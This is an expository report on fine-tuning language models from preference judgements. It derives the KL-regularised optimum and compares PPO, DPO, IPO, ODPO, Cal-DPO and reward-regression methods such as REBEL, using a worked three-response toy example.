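# Fine-tuning a language model on reward scores or on preferences: reward regression compared with DPO

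## Reward models and the policy that maximises them

A large language model assigns a probability to every text that could follow a prompt. Pretraining on web text sets those probabilities, and fine-tuning shifts them so that the answers people want become more likely. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) sorts fine-tuning methods into supervised training on example answers, training on preferences, and reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check.

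Preference training starts from judgements of which of two responses to a prompt is better. Developers can fit a reward model, a learned function that gives any response a numerical score, to these judgements and then train the language model on the scores. Or they can train the language model directly on the judgements, with a loss such as direct preference optimisation (DPO). Training on scores came first, under the name reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and was used to train ChatGPT. Reward regression is a later variant in which the language model learns to reproduce the scores through its own probabilities. Regression and DPO both follow from the same objective, which has an exact solution.

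The *policy*, $\pi(y|x)$, is the language model being trained, treated as a probability distribution over responses $y$ to a prompt $x$. The *reference policy*, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, is usually a copy of the model from before this stage of training. It stays fixed or changes only between rounds, and a penalty limits how far the policy moves from it.

### Fitting a reward model to comparisons

OpenAI's InstructGPT is a well-documented early case, and ChatGPT largely reused its methods. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes a team of about 40 contractors who ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of $K$ responses yields $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, so each prompt produced between 6 and 36 comparisons. The reward model's dataset covered 33,000 prompts. Pairs from the same ranking overlap heavily, and when OpenAI shuffled all the pairs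 together, the reward model overfitted in a single pass over the data. Keeping every pair from a prompt in the same batch fixed this. The labels are also noisy, since the contractors agreed with each other only 72.6% of the time.

Language models now supply many such judgements in place of people. Lambert reports that synthetic preferences do about as well as human ones in academic work, though the leading companies still treat their human data as a competitive advantage. Whether the judge is a person or a model, most developers keep only which response was preferred and discard how strongly it was preferred. Meta used the strength of preferences to train the reward model for Llama 2, but stopped doing so for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing gains.

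To turn comparisons into scores, one needs an assumption about how scores produce comparisons. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which R. A. Bradley and M. E. Terry published in 1952. Each response has a hidden score $r$, and the chance that a judge picks one response over another is

$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

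The difference in scores is therefore the log odds of winning. A gap of 1 means that the higher-scoring response wins 73% of the time, and a gap of 2 means 88%. (Two contractors who each follow the model at a gap of 1 would agree with each other only 61% of the time. Agreement of 72.6% fits a gap of about 1.6, if one pretends that all pairs are equally hard.)

The reward model is typically a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number for the whole response. Training minimises $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ averaged over the data, where $y_w$ is the response that the judge preferred and $y_l$ is the other one. This is maximum likelihood estimation, which means training looks for the scores that make the recorded judgements most probable.

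A single number per response cannot represent every pattern of judgements. If people favour A over B, B over C and C over A, no set of scores fits, and Gao, Chang and colleagues (2024) say in *REBEL* that such cycles are frequent in practice. Preferences also don't determine a unique set of scores. Only the difference between two scores enters the formula, so adding the same number to the score of every response to a prompt leaves the predicted preferences unchanged, and that number can differ from prompt to prompt. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), who introduced DPO in *Direct Preference Optimization*, call two reward functions equivalent when $r'(x,y) = r(x,y) + f(x)$ for some function $f$ of the prompt alone, and prove that equivalent rewards predict identical preferences.

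Comparisons between responses to the same prompt determine rewards only up to a constant for each prompt. Suppose a reward model gives 3 to a response about tax law and 1 to a poem. The training loss doesn't make these scores comparable, though they may turn out to be, since the network shares its weights across prompts. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) makes a theoretical case for collecting comparisons between responses to different prompts, which would also put rewards for different prompts on a common scale.

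### The objective and its exact solution

With a reward model in hand, the obvious next step is to train the policy for the highest score. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons to hold it back. The reward model is accurate only on responses like those in its training data, and a policy that chases the score alone can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. The standard objective therefore subtracts a penalty:

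$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot|x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|x) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot|x)\big).$$

The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence is the average of $\log(\pi(y|x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x))$ over responses sampled from the policy. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The larger $\beta$ is, the closer the policy stays to the reference and the less it can change to increase reward.

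The solution takes a few lines of algebra. Put both terms inside one expectation, write $r$ as $\beta \log \exp(r/\beta)$, and gather the logarithms:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[r - \beta \log\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\Big] = -\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\log \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)}\Big].$$

This would be a KL divergence if the denominator were a probability distribution. Its values are positive but need not add to one, so divide them by their sum, the *normalising constant* $Z(x)$:

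$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta).$$

The objective then becomes $-\beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \| \pi^*) + \beta \log Z(x)$. Only the first term depends on the policy. It is never positive and reaches zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the optimum. Ji, Lu and colleagues (2024) stress in *Towards Efficient Exact Optimization of Language Model Alignment* that this makes maximising penalised reward the same problem as matching a known distribution. The formula for $\pi^*$ is older than language-model fine-tuning, and Gao and colleagues credit it to Ziebart and colleagues (2008). Gao and colleagues write $\eta$ for $1/\beta$ and take the previous round's policy as the reference, while *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) uses $\tau$ in place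 of $\beta$.

The best policy is the reference policy with every response reweighted by the exponential of its reward divided by $\beta$. Adding a constant $f(x)$ to all rewards for a prompt $x$ multiplies the numerator and $Z(x)$ by the same factor, so the policy does not change. It therefore does not matter here that the Bradley–Terry fit leaves this constant undetermined. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* points out that a correct ordering is enough to pick the best response from a list. However, $\pi^*$ also depends on the size of the gaps between rewards, since doubling every reward has exactly the same effect as halving $\beta$.

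The formula also holds only with a KL penalty. Lambert notes that many developers who train models for reasoning now switch this penalty off. As $\beta$ shrinks to zero, $\pi^*$ puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response.

### The implicit reward

Rafailov and colleagues then run the formula backwards. Take the logarithm of the expression for $\pi^*$, multiply by $\beta$, and gather the reward and the normalising constant on one side:

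$$r(x,y) - \beta \log Z(x) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}.$$

The right-hand side is the *implicit reward*, the score that a policy assigns to a response through its own probabilities. It is positive if the response is more likely under the policy than under the reference, and negative if it is less likely. Any policy has implicit rewards, trained or not. They are all zero at the start of training, when the policy equals the reference. At the optimum, they equal the reward model's scores minus $\beta \log Z(x)$, where $\beta \log Z(x)$ is the same for every response to the prompt.

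Comparisons determine rewards only up to a constant for each prompt, so this subtraction loses nothing that they had fixed. Rafailov and colleagues prove that every family of equivalent rewards has exactly one member that some policy can express as its implicit reward, provided the reference gives every response a probability above zero. This condition always holds in theory, because a language model's probabilities are never exactly zero, but in practice some are so small that only a large difference in reward can offset them. With $\beta = 1$, a response whose reference probability is a billionth that of its rival needs a reward about 21 points higher to become equally likely.

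The term $Z(x)$ can't be computed directly because it sums over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{470}$ possible responses of 100 tokens. Losses that compare two responses to the same prompt, such as DPO, don't need $Z(x)$ because it cancels when one response's reward is subtracted from the other's. Regression on a single response has to estimate or learn it.

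A toy case makes all this concrete. Take one prompt with only three possible responses and set $\beta = 1$.

| Response | Reference probability | Reward $r$ | Reference probability × $e^{r}$ | Optimal probability | Implicit reward at the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 1 | 1.359 | 0.360 | −0.329 |
| B | 0.3 | 2 | 2.217 | 0.587 | 0.671 |
| C | 0.2 | 0 | 0.200 | 0.053 | −1.329 |

The fourth column adds up to $Z = 3.776$, so $\log Z = 1.329$. Each implicit reward is the reward minus 1.329, so the gaps between responses are unchanged. B is still 1 above A, and A is still 1 above C. Under Bradley–Terry, those gaps mean that judges pick B over A 73% of the time and B over C 88% of the time. If the reward model had output 11, 12 and 10 instead, $\log Z$ would have been 11.329 and the last two columns would have been the same.

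The optimal policy lowers the probability of response A from 0.5 to 0.360, even though A's reward is positive. A response gains probability only if its reward exceeds $\beta \log Z$, so the sign of the reward alone doesn't determine whether the response becomes more likely.

The penalty also keeps the optimal policy from always choosing the answer with the highest reward. The reference policy has an expected reward of 1.1 and no penalty, so its objective value is 1.1. A policy that always answers B has the highest possible reward, 2, but its KL divergence is $\log(1/0.3) = 1.204$, so its objective value is 0.796, lower than the reference policy's. The optimal policy has an expected reward of 1.534 and a penalty of 0.205. Its objective value is therefore 1.329, which equals $\log Z$, consistent with the derivation. Halving $\beta$ to 0.5 changes the optimal probabilities to 0.182, 0.808 and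 0.010.

### Reaching the optimum by sampling

Reinforcement learning updates the policy step by step, without evaluating the formula for $\pi^*$. In each round of proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the algorithm that OpenAI used for InstructGPT, the policy generates responses to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training program subtracts a penalty of $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, usually token by token. Another network, the value model, predicts the penalised reward to expect from each point in a response, and the *advantage* is the amount by which the outcome exceeds that prediction. PPO raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of the others. According to Lambert, one to four gradient steps per batch are common. A clipping rule removes the incentive to push the ratio of new to old probability further outside a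 narrow band around 1. The updated policy then generates new responses for the next round.

In the toy case, the first round has no penalty because the policy still equals the reference. The average reward is 1.1, so the advantages of A, B and C are −0.1, 0.9 and −1.1, and the update raises B's probability, mostly by lowering C's. As B becomes more common, its penalty grows. At the optimal probabilities, the penalised rewards of A, B and C are $1 + 0.329$, $2 - 0.671$ and $0 + 1.329$. All three equal 1.329, so no response has an advantage and the average update is zero.

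Real training only roughly approaches this point. Each update uses a small sample of responses, and Ji and colleagues identify the resulting noise as the main weakness of reinforcement learning here. Rafailov and colleagues link some of this noise to the missing $\beta \log Z(x)$, which would be a natural baseline to subtract from the reward. A value model can replace this term, but it is hard to train. PPO also needs a lot of memory, since it keeps the policy, the reference, the reward model and the value model loaded at once. Methods that fit the policy to the formula directly are appealing in large part because they need less memory.

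### Two meanings of "target reward"

The phrase "target reward" can mean the score that a given response should receive. In reward regression, the reward model supplies the target for the policy's implicit reward. Gao and colleagues, for instance, train the policy until the gap between its implicit rewards for two responses matches the gap between their rewards, so in the toy case B's implicit reward should be 1 higher than A's. For a single response, the target is its reward minus $\beta \log Z$, which is 0.671 for B. Each target applies to one prompt and one response (or one pair), and a policy that matches all of them exactly is $\pi^*$.

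"Target reward" can also mean the level that the policy's outputs should reach or stay near, which this report calls a *chosen reward level*. Neither the Bradley–Terry loss nor the KL-regularised objective contains one. The expected reward of 1.534 in the toy case results from setting $\beta = 1$, and at $\beta = 0.5$ it would be 1.798. A developer could tune $\beta$ until the expected reward matched a desired level, but the objective would still increase with reward at every point. Keeping outputs near a chosen level requires a different objective or a different input to the model. The question comes up mostly with vector rewards, which score several qualities at once.

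Aiming for a chosen reward level also requires a zero point, which regression on differences does not. A target reward of 2 has no fixed meaning if all of a prompt's scores can shift by an arbitrary constant. For InstructGPT, OpenAI shifted the reward model's output so that the contractors' demonstrations had a mean score of 0. A score of 0 then means roughly as good as a contractor's answer, but only on average, because one shift for the whole dataset does not correct for each prompt's constant.

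## What DPO and other preference losses ask of the policy

### Deriving the DPO loss

DPO takes the reward as expressed through the optimal policy, $r(x,y) = \beta \log(\pi^*(y|x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)) + \beta \log Z(x)$, and puts it into the Bradley–Terry formula. The chance of $y_w$ beating $y_l$ becomes

$$\sigma\Big(\beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)} + \beta \log Z(x) - \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)} - \beta \log Z(x)\Big).$$

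The two $Z(x)$ terms belong to the same prompt and cancel, which leaves only probabilities that a language model can compute. Rafailov and colleagues replace the unknown $\pi^*$ with the policy in training, $\pi$, and fit it by maximum likelihood:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma(m)\big], \qquad m = \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}.$$

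Here $m$ is the *margin*, the implicit reward of the preferred response minus that of the other response. The DPO loss is the reward model's training loss with the implicit reward in place of the reward model's output. Training requires the policy, the reference model and a fixed set of judged pairs, and the policy never has to generate responses.

Every margin $m$ starts at zero, which gives a loss of $\log 2 = 0.693$ per pair. A gradient step pushes $\log \pi(y_w|x)$ up and $\log \pi(y_l|x)$ down, with a strength proportional to $\sigma(-m)$. That factor is 0.5 at the start, 0.27 at a margin of 1 and 0.02 at a margin of 4, so pairs the policy already separates well have little further influence. Rafailov and colleagues found that removing the factor can cause the model to degenerate.

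In the standard DPO recipe, the reference policy generates both responses and people judge them. Developers often prefer to reuse a public dataset whose responses came from another model. If that model isn't available, Rafailov and colleagues advise first fine-tuning the reference policy on the preferred responses, to bring it closer to the data. In their experiments, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as PPO on sentiment control, summarisation and dialogue.

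DPO spread quickly. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats and colleagues, 2024) names Llama 3 and OLMo among the larger projects that adopted it, and describes DPO and IPO (a variant discussed below) as the most common methods for training on a fixed preference dataset. Researchers still build on DPO; for example, *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) keeps DPO-style training and combines several policies to curb DPO's over-optimisation, which it calls well known.

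### Where the loss is smallest

Suppose judges pick B over A with probability $p$. The expected loss is $-p \log \sigma(m) - (1-p)\log \sigma(-m)$, and setting its derivative to zero gives $\sigma(m) = p$, or

$$m = \log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

The ideal margin is therefore the log odds of the preference, which is 2.2 when judges pick B 90% of the time and 4.6 when they pick it 99% of the time. This is a standard result for logistic losses, which *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies to DPO. With enough judgements of every pair, DPO would reach exactly the optimal policy in the toy case from the previous section.

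In *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) prove that DPO has the same optimum as penalised reward maximisation with a fitted Bradley–Terry reward model, even if people's true preferences don't follow that model. Their proof assumes that the fit has a finite solution.

If judges always pick B, it has none. The loss is then $\log(1 + e^{-m})$, which keeps falling as the margin grows. To see what this does to the penalty, write the margin as a ratio of probabilities:

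$$\frac{\pi(B)}{\pi(A)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}\, e^{m/\beta}.$$

For a finite margin, a larger $\beta$ keeps this ratio closer to the reference. For an infinite margin, the optimal probability of A is zero whatever the value of $\beta$. Fisch and colleagues note that $\beta$ can only slow the approach to this solution.

A whole population is rarely unanimous about a preference, but a small sample of it often is. If 80% of people would choose B, the ideal margin is 1.39. There is a 51% chance that three people sampled from this population all choose B, and a sample of one person is always unanimous.

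Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues tested this with three responses and one comparison for each pair, all consistent with a single ranking. They trained a policy with three parameters for 18,000 steps, using ten random seeds. DPO put all the probability on the top-ranked response at every penalty strength they tried. They expect a related failure to be more common in real data. When there are many possible responses and few comparisons, many responses appear in only one comparison and lose it, and DPO's optimum gives each of these responses zero probability.

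### Optima outside the data

The margin depends only on how likely two responses are relative to each other, so it doesn't change if both lose 99% of their probability. Fisch and colleagues assume that no response appears in more than one pair and that the policy has a separate parameter for each response. Under these assumptions, they show that at every global minimum of the DPO loss, the ratio of the preferred response's probability to the other's, divided by the same ratio under the reference model, is infinite for every pair and every positive $\beta$ (Proposition 1).

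Their Corollary 1 states that a policy satisfies this condition exactly when it gives every rejected response zero probability and every preferred response a probability above zero. A global optimum can therefore place nearly all its probability on responses that don't appear in the data.

In the toy case, suppose the dataset contains only the judgement that B beats A, and $\beta = 1$. A policy that gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.001, 0.9 and 0.099 makes B 900 times as likely as A. So does a policy that gives them probabilities of 0.00001, 0.009 and 0.99099. Both have a DPO loss of 0.0007, although the second almost always answers C, the worst of the three responses, and has cut B's probability from 0.3 to 0.009.

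The corollary describes the policies that minimise the loss, not the policy that training reaches. If each response has its own parameter, gradient descent from the reference finds a good optimum in this example. It raises B's parameter, lowers A's and leaves C's unchanged, so B ends up with almost all the probability. A real network shares weights between responses, so this outcome is no longer guaranteed, and preferred responses often lose probability in practice.

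Whether the two assumptions hold depends on the dataset. A dataset with one pair per prompt has no overlapping pairs, since the same words after a different prompt count as a different response. The pairs from InstructGPT's rankings do overlap, with each response appearing in at least three of them. But overlap alone doesn't make the margins finite, as the three-response experiment shows. Finite margins require contradictory labels, where B beats A in one judgement and A beats B in another, either directly or through a chain of other responses. A single contractor's ranking contains no contradictions. Several contractors judging the same pairs would produce many, given how often they disagreed, but Fisch and colleagues expect one label per pair, or a few at most.

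The assumption of a separate parameter per response is false for a language model, but it only matters whether the model can set each pair's margin independently. If it can't, similar pairs with opposite labels act like repeated judgements of one pair and keep the margins finite. Fisch and colleagues argue that a policy with billions of parameters and far fewer training pairs has this freedom. InstructGPT's reward model overfitted within a single pass over shuffled pairs, which gives their argument some support.

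The weakest assumption is probably that training reaches an optimum. Fisch and colleagues trained their own policies for 10,000 steps of 16 examples on 30,000 pairs, a little over five passes, and used validation data to choose which version to keep. No margin becomes infinite in five passes, so it seems better to read the result as describing the direction in which training moves the margins. *Cal-DPO* (Xiao, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) tracked a DPO run on a 7-billion-parameter model and found that the margins did keep growing throughout.

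Even a low loss guarantees fairly little about how the policy ranks responses. Wills and colleagues measure how often a policy raises the likelihood of the preferred response relative to its rival, compared with the reference. They prove that this accuracy falls short of the best achievable value by at most $\sqrt{2}$ times the square root of the excess loss. An excess loss of 0.01 therefore guarantees only that the accuracy is within 14 percentage points of the best. Even when the policy has raised the preferred response's relative likelihood, that response may still be the less likely of the two, or both may have become less likely than under the reference.

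When each pair has many labels, label errors limit how far DPO pushes the policy. If 10% of labels on a unanimous preference are wrong, DPO's ideal margin drops from infinity to 2.2. With only one label per pair, the policy fits the errors. Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, treat DPO as a classifier and replace its logistic loss with a symmetric one, for which $\ell(m) + \ell(-m)$ is constant. They prove that random label errors, at rates below one half, don't change which reward function minimises such a loss. They also prove that a policy improves on the reference if its implicit rewards rank responses correctly.

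A symmetric loss has this robustness, but it ignores the strength of preferences. For example, the sigmoid loss, $\ell(m) = \sigma(-m)$, has expected value $p - (2p-1)\sigma(m)$, which keeps falling as the margin $m$ grows whenever $p$ is above one half. A 51% preference therefore has an infinite ideal margin, whereas in DPO only a unanimous preference does.

### IPO: the same target for every pair

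Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues trace DPO's problem to its use of log odds. On that scale, raising a win rate from 99% to 99.9% counts as much as raising it from 50% to 91%. In their alternative, identity preference optimisation (IPO), a response's reward is its win rate, the probability that it beats a random response from the distribution that supplied the data. The objective keeps its KL penalty, and the exact solution from the previous section still applies. Since win rates lie between 0 and 1, no two implicit rewards at the optimum can differ by more than 1.

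Computing these win rates would take many judgements per response, but single judgements can stand in for them. Write $h = m/\beta$ for the log-ratio gap, which is the margin before multiplication by $\beta$. Each judged pair enters the loss twice, once with the winner first and a target of $1/\beta$, and once with the loser first and a target of 0. The sum of the two squared errors is smallest halfway between, so the loss simplifies to

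$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(h - \frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2\Big],$$

up to a constant factor. (Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues write $\tau$ for $\beta$.) This is regression toward a constant. In terms of implicit rewards, the preferred response should score exactly half a point more than the other, for every pair and every $\beta$.

In the toy case with $\beta = 1$ and a single judgement that B beats A, IPO gives

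$$\frac{\pi(B)}{\pi(A)} = \frac{0.3}{0.5}\, e^{0.5} = 0.989.$$

The policy still answers A slightly more often than B, even though B is preferred in every comparison in the data. At $\beta = 0.1$ it answers B 89 times as often as A. The penalty strength now limits how strongly the policy favours B, whereas under DPO the ratio of B to A is infinite in both cases.

IPO constrains C's probability no more than DPO does. A policy with probabilities of 0.402, 0.398 and 0.2 fits the judgement perfectly, and so does one that gives C 99% and splits the rest between A and B in the same proportion. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) objects that the loss keeps the ratio of two responses' probabilities near its reference value without keeping either probability near the reference. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that the optimum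 is not unique when the data leave out responses that the policy can produce. Their uniqueness proof requires pairs that cover every response the reference policy might produce.

### A puzzle about chains

When a prompt has three ranked responses, the margin cannot be the same for every pair. Suppose the data contain two comparisons, in which the first response beats the second and the second beats the third. IPO can fit both exactly, with a log-ratio gap of $1/(2\beta)$ for each, but the gap between the first and third responses is then twice that.

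The ranking also implies that the first response beats the third. If that comparison is added to the data, its target gap is also 1 unit, but the other two targets add up to 2. If $g$ is the gap between neighbours, the total loss is $2(g-1)^2 + (2g-1)^2$, which is smallest at $g = 2/3$. The gap between first and third therefore shrinks from 2 units to 4/3, even though the added comparison favours the first response.

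Longer rankings make the effect larger. For $K$ ranked responses with every pair in the data, least squares gives a gap of $2/K$ between neighbours. In a ranking of nine, the longest that InstructGPT's contractors produced, the top response is 16/9 units above the bottom one. If the data contained only the eight comparisons between neighbours, it would be 8 units above.

Wills and colleagues prove that margins come from some set of scores if and only if they sum to zero around every loop of three responses, going from first to second, second to third, and third back to first. IPO's constant targets sum to $1 + 1 - 1 = 1$ unit around such a loop, so no policy can meet all three.

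IPO's theory nevertheless prescribes the smaller gap of 4/3 units. If a comparison of a response with itself counts as half a win, the win rates of the three responses against a random one of the three are 5/6, 1/2 and 1/6. The first and third differ by 2/3, and dividing that by $\beta$ gives 4/3. The gap of 2 units was wrong because the dataset left out one pair, while the derivation assumes that both responses in each pair are independent draws from the same distribution. The margins IPO produces therefore depend on which pairs a developer includes, even when the extra pairs add no information about the ranking.

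Loops affect DPO too. Suppose judges pick the first response over the second, the second over the third and the first over the third, each 73% of the time. The ranking is consistent, but the ideal margins are 1, 1 and 1, where scores would need 1, 1 and 2. If the data contain all three pairs equally often, DPO's loss is lowest at margins of about 0.68, 0.68 and 1.37, which predict win rates of roughly 66%, 66% and 80%. A larger network won't help, because no set of scores can fit these preferences exactly. Wills and colleagues bound the resulting excess loss by 1/24 of the average squared loop sum, plus a term for the limits of the network. Their analysis assumes that no preference is certain, so it doesn't cover the infinite margins that come from unanimous labels.

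### From preferences toward numerical targets

Neither DPO nor IPO distinguishes a slightly better response from a much better one when each pair has a single label. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, bring the size of the difference back in. Their loss, ODPO, is

$$-\log \sigma(m - \Delta), \qquad \Delta = \alpha\, f\big(\text{score}(x,y_w) - \text{score}(x,y_l)\big),$$

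where $f$ is an increasing function, and the scores come from a reward model, a classifier or human ratings. Setting $\alpha = 0$ gives DPO.

The offset makes the gradient weight on a pair fall off at a larger margin. With $\Delta = 2$, the weight starts at 0.88 and is still 0.5 when the margin reaches 2, where DPO's weight would be 0.12. Pairs with a wide gap in scores therefore keep affecting the policy for longer. The loss continues to fall beyond the offset, and a single label still has an infinite ideal margin, so the offset is not a target in the regression sense.

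Amini and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews and compared runs by average reward and by KL divergence from the starting model. ODPO produced all the runs that no other run beat on both measures with 5,000 and 10,000 pairs, and 66% of them with 7,500. In a similar experiment on avoiding toxic text, its share was 100% with 8,000 and 9,000 pairs and 57% with 10,000. ODPO did well, but it used the scores, while DPO used only which response had won. The comparison therefore shows that the extra information helps, but is weaker evidence that an offset is the best way to use it.

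Cal-DPO goes further and gives each response a number to hit. Xiao and colleagues add two squared errors to a logistic preference loss:

$$-\log \sigma(u_w - u_l) + \Big(u_w - \frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2 + \Big(u_l + \frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2, \qquad u = \log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}.$$

The general version uses $r(x,y)/\beta$ as the target for each response. When only judgements are available, Xiao and colleagues set the reward to $+1/2$ for the winner and $-1/2$ for the loser, which gives the formula above. They report that this improves on DPO across reasoning benchmarks and that the implicit reward of preferred responses stays positive during training.

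The squared terms make the optimum finite. They also fix the probability of each judged response separately, so the total probability left for all other responses is no longer arbitrary. The table gives the optimum of each loss for the toy case, with $\beta = 1$ and one judgement that B beats A.

| Loss | Ideal margin | $\pi(B)/\pi(A)$ | Probability of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | infinite | infinite | anything below 1 |
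| ODPO, any finite offset | infinite | infinite | anything below 1 |
| IPO | 0.5 | 0.989 | anything below 1 |
| Cal-DPO | 1.23 | 2.05 | 0.175 |

Without its logistic term, Cal-DPO's optimal margin would be exactly 1, which at $\beta = 0.1$ is a log-ratio gap of 10. The logistic term moves the optimal gap by less than 0.0001 from that target, so for a single pair the method is effectively regression.

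However, its targets leave out the normalising constant. Suppose half of the reference policy's probability lies on winning responses and half on losing ones, with $\beta = 0.1$. Meeting every target would multiply each winner's probability by $e^5$, or about 148, and the probabilities would add up to about 74 instead of 1. This contradiction may never show up in training, because the responses in the data usually make up a tiny share of the total probability. The exact solution subtracts $\beta \log Z(x) = 0.43$ from both rewards, which turns the targets of $+0.5$ and $-0.5$ into $+0.07$ and $-0.93$. The gap between winner and loser is still 1, but the winners' probability can at most double.

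## Regression on reward differences between two responses

Cal-DPO's targets can contradict each other because they leave out $\beta \log Z(x)$, which nobody can compute directly. Regression on the difference between two responses doesn't need this term. At the optimum, each response's implicit reward is its reward minus $\beta \log Z(x)$, so for two responses to the same prompt the ideal margin is

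$$\big(r(x,y_1) - \beta \log Z(x)\big) - \big(r(x,y_2) - \beta \log Z(x)\big) = r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2).$$

The squared loss trains the policy's actual margin $m$ toward this value:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2) - m\big)^2\Big].$$

Fisch and colleagues call this reward model distillation, because the policy learns to reproduce another model's scores. Mao and colleagues (2024) and Gao and colleagues independently proposed the same loss. The pairs don't need preference labels, and the order of the two responses doesn't matter, since swapping them flips the sign of both the reward difference and the margin. A developer can collect as many pairs as the budget allows and score them all with the reward model before training starts.

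In the toy case, B has a reward of 2 and A has a reward of 1, so the target margin is 1. The loss on this pair starts at 1, because every margin starts at zero, and it reaches zero when

$$\frac{\pi(B)}{\pi(A)} = \frac{0.3}{0.5}\, e^{1} = 1.631.$$

The optimal policy has the same ratio, 0.587 to 0.360.

### When the minimiser is the optimal policy

Theorem 1 of Fisch and colleagues shows that, under three conditions, any policy that minimises the squared loss over all possible policies also maximises the KL-regularised objective, whatever the value of $\beta$. The reference policy must give every possible response a probability above zero. Every pair of possible responses to every prompt must have some chance of appearing in the training data. The reward must be deterministic and finite everywhere.

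The optimal policy $\pi^*$ has a loss of zero, so every minimiser must also have a loss of zero. A minimiser's margin therefore equals the reward difference for every pair, so its implicit reward equals $r(x,y)$ minus a term $c(x)$ that depends only on the prompt. Solving for the policy gives $\pi(y|x) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)\,e^{-c(x)/\beta}$. Probabilities must add to one, so $c(x)$ must equal $\beta \log Z(x)$. The minimiser is therefore $\pi^*$, although the loss does not require computing $Z(x)$. The argument does not use the Bradley–Terry model, so the scores can come from any source.

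Without full support, the last step fails. If the toy dataset contains only the pair A and B, the squared loss doesn't determine C's probability, and neither do DPO and IPO. Fisch and colleagues point out that a finite reward rules out the solutions in which DPO gives rejected responses zero probability. This helps, but it doesn't stop probability from moving to responses outside the data.

The theorem's condition is stronger than necessary. The pairs A–B and A–C are enough to determine all three probabilities, since the gap between B and C follows by subtraction. Any set of pairs that links all the responses, directly or through other responses, is also enough. The targets all come from one set of scores, so they never conflict, and adding more pairs does not change the optimum.

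Fisch and colleagues describe IPO as the special case in which the winner of each pair has a reward of 1 and the loser has a reward of 0. (The target margin is then 1 instead of IPO's 1/2, so matching the two losses requires doubling $\beta$.) But these rewards are assigned separately for each pair, so IPO's targets can conflict, unlike those from a reward model, which gives each response a single score. For example, the middle response in a chain of three wins one comparison and loses the other, so it would need rewards of both 1 and 0, and the theorem wouldn't apply.

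No real dataset has enough pairs to link every possible response to a prompt. With one pair per prompt, the data determine only the ratio of the two responses' probabilities, and the rest depends on how the network generalises. Sampling both responses from the reference policy would link every response in theory, because a language model gives each one some probability, but a finite sample contains almost none of them.

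### REBEL: regression in rounds

One remedy is to keep sampling new responses as the policy changes. Gao and colleagues do this in REBEL, short for "regression to relative reward based RL". Each round has four steps:

1. Take a batch of prompts. For each prompt, sample one response $y$ from the current policy $\pi_t$ and a second response $y'$ from a base distribution $\mu$, which can be a fixed dataset or $\pi_t$ itself.
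2. Score both responses with the reward model.
3. Train the policy on the squared loss, with $\pi_t$ as the reference policy:
$$\Big(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_t(y|x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y'|x)}{\pi_t(y'|x)} - \big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big)\Big)^2.$$
4. Make the trained policy the new reference, $\pi_{t+1}$, and start again.

The algorithm is simpler than PPO because it has no value model and no clipping rule. In most of their language experiments, Gao and colleagues sampled both responses from the current policy. In one variant, they sampled five responses to each prompt and kept the best and the worst, which puts better responses into the data and widens the reward gap between the two.

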